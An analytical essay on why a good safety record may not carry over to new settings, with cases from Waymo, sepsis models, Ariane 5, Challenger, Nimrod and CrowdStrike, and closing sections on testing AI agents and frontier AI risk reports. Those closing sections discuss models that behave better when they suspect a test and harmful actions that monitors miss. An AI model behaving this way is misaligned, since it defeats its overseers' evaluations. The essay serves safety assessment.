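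The Austin result could easily be due to chance. With one crash instead of two, Waymo's crash rate would have been 48 per cent below the human rate, and with three, 55 per cent above it. Even if the cars were 68 per cent safer than human drivers in Austin, they would have had two or more crashes in that distance about 13 per cent of the time. The data are also compatible with cars that crash three times as often as human drivers there, so two crashes are too few to show whether the move to Austin went well or badly.

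Chance is a poor explanation for the difference in Waymo's advantage over human drivers between Phoenix and San Francisco. If the advantage were the same in both cities, crash counts this far apart would occur less than once in a thousand times. Most of the difference comes from the human drivers, whose crash rate was about half as high in San Francisco (2.40 per million miles) as in Phoenix (4.63). Waymo's crash rate was about 40 per cent higher in San Francisco, which could be due to chance.

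People in San Francisco probably don't crash half as often as people in Phoenix. Human drivers had injury crashes at nearly the same rate in the two cities, 1.27 and 1.33 per million miles, so the difference in overall crash rates comes almost entirely from crashes without injuries, which drivers more often fail to report. The damage threshold for a police report was also lower in Arizona, at $300 compared with $1,000 in California. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) also suggests that inconsistent reporting may explain San Francisco's smaller gap. On injury crashes alone, Waymo's reduction was about 81 per cent in Phoenix, 75 per cent in San Francisco and 78 per cent in Los Angeles. These figures are based on only 14 crashes, but they don't suggest that the cars did much worse in the other two cities than in Phoenix.

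The benchmark has other weaknesses. The human figures for San Francisco cover the whole urban area, including Oakland, but Waymo drove mostly in the city, where denser traffic probably makes crashes more common. Official mileage for human drivers rose by 29 per cent in San Francisco in 2024 and fell by 18 per cent in Phoenix. Teoh and colleagues think this may reflect a data error or a change in reporting, though they found it did not change their overall conclusions.

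The cars' ability therefore seems to have carried over reasonably well to San Francisco and Los Angeles. The mix of streets and the recording of human crashes probably changed, and an assessor who did not adjust the 35 per cent figure for these changes would wrongly attribute their effects to the cars.

### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

Drivers have to stop and wait when a school bus stops with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

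In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed this to a software update, although its recent entry into both cities makes it look like a failure of transfer. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the road. Waymo knew of no such event before 22 September, about a week after most of the fleet received the release.

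The mistake was therefore to assume that the system had stayed the same. Millions of miles with the old prediction method were weak evidence about how the new one would interact with a feature that nobody had changed. It is less clear whether anything about Austin or Atlanta made the problem worse. Education Week (2026) reported no documented violations in the main school district in Los Angeles, where Waymo also operates. The cars may have met stopped buses less often there, or fewer violations may have been recorded, since at least some of Austin's buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo whether the cars' approach to school buses varied by location, and how many times each car had encountered a stopped bus. Without those encounter counts, nobody can turn the 19 and the six into comparable rates.

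Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. The new software no longer prioritized clearing the road over waiting for a school bus. Austin's school district wrote that five of the 19 violations it reported happened after Waymo reassured it about software updates in a letter of 5 November, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of the cars involved may not have had the update yet, because the rollout continued until 17 November.

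A violation in Austin on 12 January 2026 is harder to excuse. The car stopped for a bus and asked a remote human assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus. The car was right to stop, and if it had kept waiting, the assistant's mistake would not have mattered. The November fix dealt with one reason for passing a bus, but the reason here was an error by a person whose help was part of the system.

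In November 2026 the regulator opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo responded that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

The regulator's statement shows that the fix did not end the violations, but it may still have made them rarer. The fault was widespread for only about two months before the fix, and the period since is much longer. Suppose there were ten violations in those two months and twelve in the following year. Most would have come after the fix, yet the number per month would have fallen by 80 per cent. A full comparison would also account for changes in the fleet's size and the number of buses it met. A lack of citations is also weaker evidence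 than a lack of violations, since police can cite only the violations they learn about.

None of the incidents in the recall report caused a collision, so they would not appear in any comparison of crash rates, including the one by Teoh and colleagues, however often they happened.

### Flooded roads and closed freeways

Two further recalls in 2026 concerned situations that the earlier record barely covered, if it covered them at all.

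Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reported that on 20 April an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The regulator described the defect as software that may let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, with software going back to March 2022. Waymo's stated design domain includes all rain, but a car that can handle falling rain may still fail to recognise water too deep to cross. On the same day, Waymo tightened the weather limits on where the cars could go and updated their maps. This narrowed its claim about where the cars could operate while engineers worked on the software, which is sensible when a new situation has shown the old claim to be too broad.

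The other recall followed an expansion to a new kind of road. Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in three metropolitan areas in November 2025, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. Its driverless cars hadn't used freeways in the years that Teoh and colleagues studied, so those 50 million miles contain no information about freeway driving. In April 2026, Waymo's safety committee began reviewing six events, from two days that month, in which cars had failed to recognise closures. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis Because They Could Drive Into* quotes the recall notice, which gives two causes. Some cars failed to recognise the construction zone, and some prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of it.

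The second cause resembles the one behind the school-bus violations. In both cases, the car followed a rule that is usually right even though it conflicted with a more important one. A record of either rule working well on its own would not reveal this problem. According to NHTSA, Waymo stopped freeway driving, began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

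### Sepsis models in new hospitals

Hospitals have had similar trouble with software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, developed a sepsis model with data from three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

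The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, of which about one in eight involved sepsis, and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays that did.

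One possible cause of the gap is how the outcome was recorded. Epic had relied partly on billing codes to decide who had sepsis, whereas the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria, so the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. Epic objected that the study had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. In 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had changed its definition of when sepsis begins and now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients first. With that advice, Epic largely gave up the claim that one fixed model will work everywhere.

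Doctors' behavior is another possible cause. The original model used antibiotic orders among its inputs, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that the model did little better than chance on predictions made before doctors had begun to act on such suspicions. If a model partly reflects doctors' suspicions, its apparent accuracy will depend on how early they order tests and drugs, which varies between hospitals. Even if that accuracy carried over fully to a new hospital, the model could still be of little use there.

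Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University in North Carolina, transferred much better to new hospitals. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation of a sepsis machine learning model* (Valan and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 emergency visits at four sites of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.96 at every site. The relationship between patients' measurements and sepsis was evidently similar enough in Ohio for the model to rank patients accurately.

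The AUCs of 0.63 for Epic's model and 0.91 for Sepsis Watch aren't directly comparable, because the models were tested on different kinds of patients. Many people in an emergency department, where Sepsis Watch was tested, have problems such as a sprained ankle, and a model can easily rank them below someone with sepsis. Patients already admitted to hospital, on whom Epic's model was tested, are harder to tell apart. A model with a high AUC can also produce many false alarms when sepsis is rare. Sepsis Watch's average precision, roughly the share of alerts that are right, averaged over different alert thresholds, was only 0.18 to 0.25. The study used past records, so it tested the model's predictions but not whether staff in Ohio would respond to them as well as staff at Duke. The Swedish mammography trial is stronger on that point because it tested radiologists and software together.

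### What a pooled average hides

Austin accounted for about 1 per cent of the miles in the IIHS study. If Waymo's cars had crashed there ten times as often as human drivers, they would have had about 19 crashes instead of two. The pooled reduction would have dropped only from 68 per cent to 60, and most readers would still have concluded that the cars were safer than human drivers in all four cities.

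Pooling data from different hospitals can also make a useless model look useful. Suppose 20 per cent of patients have sepsis in one hospital and 2 per cent in another of equal size, and a model gives every patient in the first the same high score and every patient in the second the same low score. The model can't distinguish between patients within either hospital, so its AUC in each is 0.5, but its pooled AUC is 0.73 because a patient with sepsis is more likely to be in the first hospital. It wouldn't help a doctor choose which patient on a ward to examine first. Separate figures are worth having even within one organisation, because performance can vary there too. Lyons and colleagues (2023) found that the performance of Epic's model varied across nine hospitals in a single network.

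Results from several sites may also provide little evidence about the next one. Waymo's cars had clearly fewer crashes than human drivers in three cities, not counting Austin, where the result was undecided. If those three were a random sample of cities, the reasoning behind the 3/*n* bound would support only the claim that the cars would do worse than people in fewer than 63 per cent of cities. A clear success in a fourth city would lower that limit to 53 per cent, but another 50 million miles in Phoenix would not change it. The true share of cities where the cars would do worse is probably much lower, since engineers know a good deal about why the cars work and can test them before opening a new service, but confidence in a lower share has to come from that knowledge and those tests.

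## Accidents in which past success was taken as proof

The first Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. It carried two copies of a guidance unit that measures which way a rocket is pointing and how it is moving. The unit's design and software were nearly the same as those of one that had worked well on the older Ariane 4. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the official report by the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, explains why success on Ariane 4 did not ensure that the unit would work on Ariane 5.

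### A rocket on a new trajectory

Before launch, part of the unit's software worked out which way was down and which way was north. On Ariane 4 this part kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that engineers could restart an interrupted countdown quickly. They had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the software still ran during the flight.

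The software calculated a number that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity and copied it into a format that can hold nothing larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number became too large. The backup unit shut itself down, and the active unit, which ran identical software, did the same less than a tenth of a second later. The main computer treated the active unit's error data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not happened.

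Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including this one, because they believed that physical limits or a large margin made an error impossible. They were right about this variable on Ariane 4. The project's partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody had to test the unit against it. The board presumed that the unneeded feature was kept because people thought it unwise to change software that had worked well.

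The Ariane 4 flights provided no evidence on this point, because the number could not reach the limit on that rocket's trajectory. A unit with the flaw would have had the same clean record as one without it. In Good and Turing's terms, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the weight of evidence is zero and would still be zero after a thousand more flights.

Engineers could have exposed the flaw on the ground by putting the unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated signals for the Ariane 5 trajectory. They had planned to include the real units in full-flight simulations, but in 1992 they decided to use a software substitute, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

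The backup did not help because the designers had prepared only for random hardware faults, and this was a systematic fault that both units shared.

### Damaged seals and a "safety factor of three"

The Space Shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, each assembled from segments. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments against the hot gas inside. On 28 January 1986 a joint in *Challenger*'s right booster leaked, and all seven people aboard died.

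The designers expected that hot gas would never touch the rings that sealed the joints in the space shuttle's boosters, but it damaged one on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. *An Accident Rooted in History*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, reports that NASA and Thiokol, which made the boosters, responded to further damage over the following years by increasing the amount they considered acceptable. Their reviews tracked only problems outside previous experience, so the damage they accepted became part of the experience they used to judge the next flight. In July 1985 a NASA manager formally declared the seal problem a constraint on launches, then waived the constraint for six flights in a row.

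The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, which describes how officials argued that the damage left a margin of safety. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three".

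Feynman compared the shuttle's eroded O-rings to a cracked beam in a bridge. Engineers may design a bridge to hold three times the expected load, in case a load is heavier or the steel weaker than they think. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing, because the design did not allow for any crack. Nobody understood why the rings eroded more on some flights than on others, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next flight.

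NASA had a formula for the greatest possible erosion, but Thiokol's engineers had fitted it to scattered data. In April 1985 a ring in a different joint, at the nozzle, eroded by 0.171 inches, though the predicted maximum was 0.090. NASA's explanation was that this ring had never sealed and that a leak test had been too weak to reveal the problem. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested that if the analysis was wrong for one joint, NASA should at least have doubted it for the other.

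The same flights can look like a good or a bad record, depending on what counts as a failure. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. Even this supports only the claim that the chance of a loss was below about 12 per cent per flight, though NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000 and working engineers at roughly 1 in 100. If the claim is instead that the joints between segments worked as designed, the record contains seven failures in 23 flights. (The boosters from the other flight sank.)

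A part's survival despite damage can be evidence of a safety margin if engineers know how fast the damage grows and what might speed it up. Feynman discusses cracked turbine blades in the shuttle's main engines. The Federal Aviation Administration counted a cracked blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a blade that broke completely, and by that definition no engine had failed. Three engines had run for long periods with cracked blades that did not break, and Feynman accepted that cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them in time. But he doubted that anyone knew the growth rate well enough to rely on it.

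### The coldest launch

*Challenger*'s last launch also took place in new conditions. The joints between segments were at 31°F, and the coldest previous launch had been at 53°F. Hot gas had damaged the joints on all four earlier flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

The night before the Challenger launch, managers looked only at the flights with O-ring damage, which had launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. They left out the undamaged flights, which had all launched in warm weather.

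A change in how NASA checked these joints for leaks could instead explain the pattern. In early 1984 NASA raised the test pressure, which probably blew more holes in the putty that protected the rings, and all four cold flights came after that. But the link with temperature remains among the 15 flights from then on. Gas damaged these joints on all four cold flights and on two of the eleven warm ones. If temperature made no difference, the six damaged flights would include all four cold ones only about once in 90 times.

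Thiokol also had laboratory results that suggested a cause. Its engineers squeezed a ring and then let the gap widen, as happened at ignition. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when they stopped the test. Thiokol reported this to NASA in August 1985.

The evidence looked less clear at the time. In testimony to the commission, Thiokol's Allan McDonald agreed that much of the data was inconclusive, since the second-worst leak past a seal of this type had occurred on one of the warmest launches. He added that the planned launch was "far from our experience base", which was a reason to give the earlier flights little weight, whatever the temperature data showed. *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, describes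 how Thiokol at first advised in writing against launching below 53°F. Its managers then reversed that advice over their engineers' objections.

### An aircraft that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) says that leaking fuel ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

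The Nimrod's safety case was finished only the year before the accident. According to passages of the accident review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, it took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. It missed the main dangers, and the review blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

This assumption was harmful because it made the search for hazards seem unnecessary. The review said the work became a paperwork exercise. People collected documents to show the aircraft was safe when they should have been looking for gaps. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the Ministry of Defence had hired BAE Systems to produce the safety case and accepted the result with little challenge.

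The aircraft's design changed during those 30 years. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* dates the relevant flaws to 1969, 1979 and 1989, so the aircraft had flown with all of them for at most 16 years when the safety case was finished. Earlier incidents should also have served as a warning.

Even 30 years without a fire, with an unchanged design, would have been weak evidence against a rare fire risk. If a flaw destroys one aircraft in the fleet every 30 years on average, there is a 37 per cent chance that it destroys none in a given 30 years. To find such a flaw, engineers have to look for places where leaking fuel could reach something hot. According to the summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the review concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks from the hot-air duct and the air-to-air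 refuelling modification, and so prevented the accident.

### A data file that crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a serious error stops the whole computer. The company often sends the software small data files that describe new kinds of attack to look for. On 19 July 2024 one of these files crashed about 8.5 million computers, disrupting hospitals, banks and airlines. Shaw cites an estimate of more than $5 billion in damage.

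The fault that crashed Windows computers in July 2024 had been in CrowdStrike's software since February. According to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a new feature allowed each data file to refer to 21 values, but the program supplied only 20. Every earlier file for the feature, and all 12 automated test cases, accepted any 21st value, so the program never had to read it and the fault did no harm. The file released in July required a specific 21st value. The program tried to read a value that wasn't there, and Windows crashed.

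CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives three reasons why the company released the file: a stress test in March, trust in the program that checks new files, and the success of earlier releases. The checking program wrongly assumed that 21 values would be available, and the stress test had not used the 21st. The earlier releases were one file in March and three in April.

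Customers' computers all had the same four files during the four months of trouble-free operation, so for a claim about the next file, the record was closer to four trials than to millions. By the reasoning behind the 3/*n* bound, four successes support only the claim that a new file fails less than 53 per cent of the time. None of the four files used the 21st value, so the record included no trials of files that did.

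A program could have compared the two numbers, 20 and 21, automatically, and CrowdStrike wrote such a check on the day of the crash. Trying the new file on a few computers first would also have revealed the fault. The company already released new versions of its software in stages, starting with its own computers, but it did not release the data files this way. Shaw observes that data matter as much as code in real systems and that people validate them less often.

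These details come from CrowdStrike's own reports, not an outside inquiry. The company had an interest in making the cause look narrow, though it admitted in the reports that several safeguards were missing.

### Three errors that need different checks

The context had changed for Ariane 5. People counted near-failures of the shuttle's seals as successes. CrowdStrike's record covered only part of the system. The Nimrod's record had all three problems to some degree, since the design had changed, people had discounted earlier incidents, and flying hours provided little evidence about a rare combination of leaking fuel and a hot pipe.

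Comparing the old conditions with the new ones would have revealed the difference in velocity on Ariane 5, and it should have stopped *Challenger* from launching in the cold. It would not have revealed the faulty joint before a warm launch. It would also have missed the CrowdStrike fault, because the customers' computers had not changed. A proven-in-use rule based only on conditions of use would miss the same kinds of fault.

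Engineers can avoid counting near-failures as successes by writing down, before the system goes into service, what the design should do, and recording every departure from that as a failure. NASA instead changed its limit on acceptable damage after each inspection. Engineers can address the third error by listing which inputs and functions the system has used. Such a list would have shown that no CrowdStrike file had ever used the 21st value, however many computers had run the software.

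### What accident reports leave out

Accident investigators can establish in detail how an inference failed. The Ariane investigators recovered both guidance units from the wreckage and read the active unit's memory, and the data matched their simulation. One such case refutes the idea that a good record always carries over to a new setting.

Accident reports can't show how often such inferences fail, because nobody sets up an inquiry when a reused part works. This is the reverse of Abraham Wald's problem, which was that he had data only on the aircraft that came back. Suppose engineers reuse proven parts in 1,000 projects and ten of the projects fail. All ten accident reports will describe people who relied on past success, but the people in the other 990 projects relied on it too. Someone who reads only the reports can't tell whether the failure rate was 1 per cent or 50 per cent, or whether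 reuse was a mistake. If newly designed parts would have caused 20 of the projects to fail, reuse halved the risk.

Investigators also know which warning mattered. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board noted that the programme's reviews had resolved thousands of problems, and that errors of this type are hard to find. The Board's claim that a test would have exposed the flaw is very strong, because investigators could run the software again. The Nimrod review's claim that a better safety case would have prevented the accident is plausible but harder to check, because it depends on what people would have noticed and done.

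### Evidence that proven designs are safer

Reuse probably helps in most cases, because engineers have already found and fixed many of a proven design's faults, while a new design brings new ones. The decision to leave Ariane 4's software unchanged also had some justification, since any change to working software can introduce an error.

Feynman reported that the shuttle's main engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half of that time. If the failure rate had stayed constant, the chance of 13 or more falling in the first half would have been about 1 in 100. For solid-fuel rockets in general, 121 of nearly 2,900 flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a more reasonable figure for mature rockets, once engineers had fixed the errors that appear in the first few flights.

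These figures suggest that a design improves as people use and repair it, but they don't show how much of that improvement remains when engineers reuse the design in a different machine. To measure that, someone would have to compare reused and new parts across many projects, including those where nothing went wrong.

Thiokol based the shuttle's boosters on those of the Titan III, one of the most reliable solid rockets ever built, which had flown more than 1,000 such joints without a failure. Even if the shuttle's joints had been identical, that record would have supported only an upper limit of 0.3 per cent on each joint's chance of failure, or nearly 2 per cent for the six on each flight. But the Titan's joints had tightly fitting insulation that kept most of the gas away from the ring, while the shuttle's relied on putty alone. The shuttle's joints were also more likely to bend under pressure.

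In 1982, NASA justified keeping the shuttle's joint by saying it was "basically the same" as the Titan's. Two years later, George Morefield, chief engineer at another shuttle contractor, cited the same Titan record in a memo to NASA. He had compared how the two joints worked and thought the shuttle's was more likely to fail.

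## General-purpose AI models and agents

A general-purpose AI model has no single operational profile, because its users decide what job it does. One office may have it draft letters, while another runs it for hours as an *agent*, which works through a long task by itself using tools such as a web browser. A driverless taxi, by contrast, does one job, and its operator can count how often it meets a cyclist or a flooded road. To reweight a general-purpose model's past failure rates for a new customer, its maker would need to know what the customer will ask for and how often the model fails at it, and usually nobody knows either of these things.

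The record also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, assessed the risk from the models it had on 15 July 2026. By November it was reporting test results for Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions later than the Mythos 5 it had assessed. Even without a new version, an agent that keeps notes from earlier tasks or gains access to another database is no longer quite the system that people tested. Unlike a mechanical part such as a valve, a model may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test.

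### Testing agents for military command

In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised rigorous testing. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, asked how much confidence such testing could justify. They reviewed 240 documented testing and evaluation practices and found eight assumptions about the system under test. Agents weaken all of them:

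| Assumption | Why it is weaker for an agent |
|---|---|
| People can set bounds on what the system might do | It chooses its own steps towards a goal |
| People can specify its inputs | It chooses which sources to consult |
| Its connections to other systems are fixed | It may gain tools or further agents after certification |
| Its behaviour is repeatable | Each output becomes the next input, so small differences can grow |
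| Test evidence stays current | Its memory changes even if nobody updates it |
| Its objective stays the same | The objective may shift under operational pressure |
| Good parts make a good whole | Two agents' plans may each be valid and still conflict |
| People can supervise it | Operators understand it less well and have less time to step in |

If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will finish a 50-step task without an error about 60 per cent of the time. But the errors probably aren't independent, because an early mistake changes what the agent sees later. Testers therefore can't work out the reliability of a whole task from that of single steps, and have to test whole tasks, which take longer and vary more.

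Richard and colleagues argue that the weak point is the inference from test results to behaviour in the field. A team could complete every required test and still have little reason to expect the same behaviour in use. They reviewed methods, so their evidence doesn't show how often test results have misled people.

Richard and colleagues think narrower claims are still possible if the methods for supporting them mature. Testers might claim that an agent works within a bounded set of missions, that its whole sequence of steps was correct and not just its final answer, that software blocks certain actions while it runs, or that its results vary by a known amount between runs. For example, engineers could check the claim that "this agent cannot send an order without an officer's approval", whereas "this agent plans supply deliveries safely" is too broad. The narrower claim would not show whether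 the officer reads the orders before approving them, and the researchers did not assess how well people can supervise agents.

Some evidence about an agent can only come from using it, so people have to keep revisiting the decision to field it. Where evidence is missing, Richard and colleagues would manage the remaining doubt by stating when the existing evidence expires and who is responsible for it. In a hypothetical case, an agent's test results might expire after 60 days, or sooner if it gains a new tool or its answers to a fixed set of reference tasks change noticeably. A named officer would then have to repeat the tests or withdraw the agent. The expiry date stops people from relying on the evidence indefinitely just because nobody was responsible for checking whether it still applied, though it doesn't make the evidence stronger.

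### A safety case for a frontier model

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models. The top claim in their example is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two sub-claims support it. The first is that, even without its safeguards, the system would not make attackers who use conventional methods more effective in any realistic setting. The second is that the system poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

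This is an *inability* argument, because it rests on what the model cannot do. Developers can also argue that the model could cause harm, but that either something prevents it (a *control* argument) or people can rely on it not to (a *trustworthiness* argument).

Barrett and colleagues needed probabilities for the claims at the bottom of the argument, some of which concern future events with no record to consult. They used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise their answers, but with language models in place of the experts. An outsider can rerun this procedure and read the reasoning more easily than with a panel of people. However, the procedure can produce the same wrong estimate every time, and models that learned from much the same text may share the same mistakes, as the seven geotechnical engineers apparently did.

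Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of the case with seven components and found that 95 per cent confidence in the fragment's main claim required 99.3 per cent confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). If a complete case had 70 such components, the same confidence in each would give only about 61 per cent confidence overall. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify 99.3 per cent confidence in judgements about what attackers will do.

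This calculation assumes that every component must be true and that the doubts are independent. Barrett and colleagues point out that other structures might work better, such as several different arguments for the same claim. But for a frontier model, those arguments may all depend on the same tests. The researchers still found the exercise useful because looking for doubts and estimating their importance improved the case. They also note that no standard for frontier AI specifies how much assurance is enough, so developers have to decide for themselves.

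Bloomfield and Rushby objected in 2024 that assurance requires a near-complete understanding of the system, which nobody has for a large neural network. They would trust the model less and surround it with simpler guards that engineers do understand. Their objection applies less to an inability argument, because a tester can show that a model fails at a task without knowing how it works. The tester still has to be sure that the model was trying and that a better prompt wouldn't have helped. A trustworthiness argument doesn't have this advantage, because it needs a reason to expect good behaviour in situations nobody has tested, where understanding matters most.

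### Anthropic's claim that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a real argument of this kind. It concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low for the models Anthropic had on 15 July, including Mythos 5 and a more capable model used only internally. It defines misalignment roughly as processing inside a model that could influence its behaviour and that a fully informed person would consider unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. This definition excludes honest mistakes and careless code, so the conclusion leaves out some ways a model could do serious damage.

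The argument has four main grounds:

| Ground | Anthropic's claim | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited capability | The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | A more capable model, or an ability that tests missed |
| Earlier models | Experience with them makes severe, widespread misalignment unlikely in the current ones | A change in training, or a problem that nobody noticed |
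| Training and alignment tests | The training is somewhat unlikely to have caused such misalignment, and the tests make it unlikely | Models that behave better when they suspect a test |
| Monitoring and other safeguards | Catastrophic harm from most kinds of misalignment is likely to be mitigated | Harmful actions that monitors miss |

Covert capabilities are, in effect, the abilities a model would need to do harm without people or monitoring software noticing. The other grounds for confidence depend heavily on models lacking these abilities. As the blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic itself accepts that many of its other claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities.

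The grounds for confidence therefore can't be treated as independent checks. Suppose alignment tests would miss a dangerous model 10 per cent of the time, and monitoring would independently miss its actions 10 per cent of the time. Both would miss only 1 per cent of the time. But if there were a 5 per cent chance that the model had covert capabilities strong enough to defeat both, the chance that both would miss would rise to about 6 per cent, with 5 percentage points coming from the possibility of covert capabilities.

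Experience with earlier models can't justify much confidence by itself either. Even if ten earlier models had all been free of severe misalignment, and people would certainly have noticed any, the reasoning behind the 3/*n* bound would limit the next model's chance of severe misalignment to only 26 per cent. Greater confidence has to come from knowing that the next model's training resembles the earlier training in the respects that matter.

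Anthropic is also less confident about misalignment that appears only in particular contexts than about misalignment that appears widely. thezvi objects that the context could be the model's belief that nobody is testing it, in which case tests would be unlikely to find the problem. Anthropic's specific claims pointed to a "very low" risk, which it sensibly raised to "low" to allow for uncertainty, but it gave no number for either phrase. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies' claims about loss of control are generally too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra thinks outside investigators would currently do more good by producing and publishing evidence than by checking such claims.

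### METR's review

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

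They were also not confident that the methods behind the report would have detected a higher risk. If Anthropic would probably have concluded that the risk was low even if it wasn't, its conclusion should change an outsider's mind very little.

After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, with no way of finding out. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but the reviewers say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. A company with a veto might let through only favourable reviews, but this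 one was not very favourable.

### Why a limit on capability expires

Anthropic and METR reached the same conclusion about July's models, but for reasons that would hold for different lengths of time. If a model is safe because its developers trained it well, a more capable model that they train equally well might be safe too. If it is safe because it can't carry out a harmful plan, making it more capable removes that reason. This can happen without any earlier failure, and the only warning may be a higher score on a software engineering test.

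According to Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, evidence about similar models gave strong reassurance against harms that would require a model to work very reliably for a long time without being detected, but less against harm from a single action. The report also set out when its assessment would still apply to a later model, which is the kind of expiry condition that Richard and colleagues recommend. The assessment covered Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

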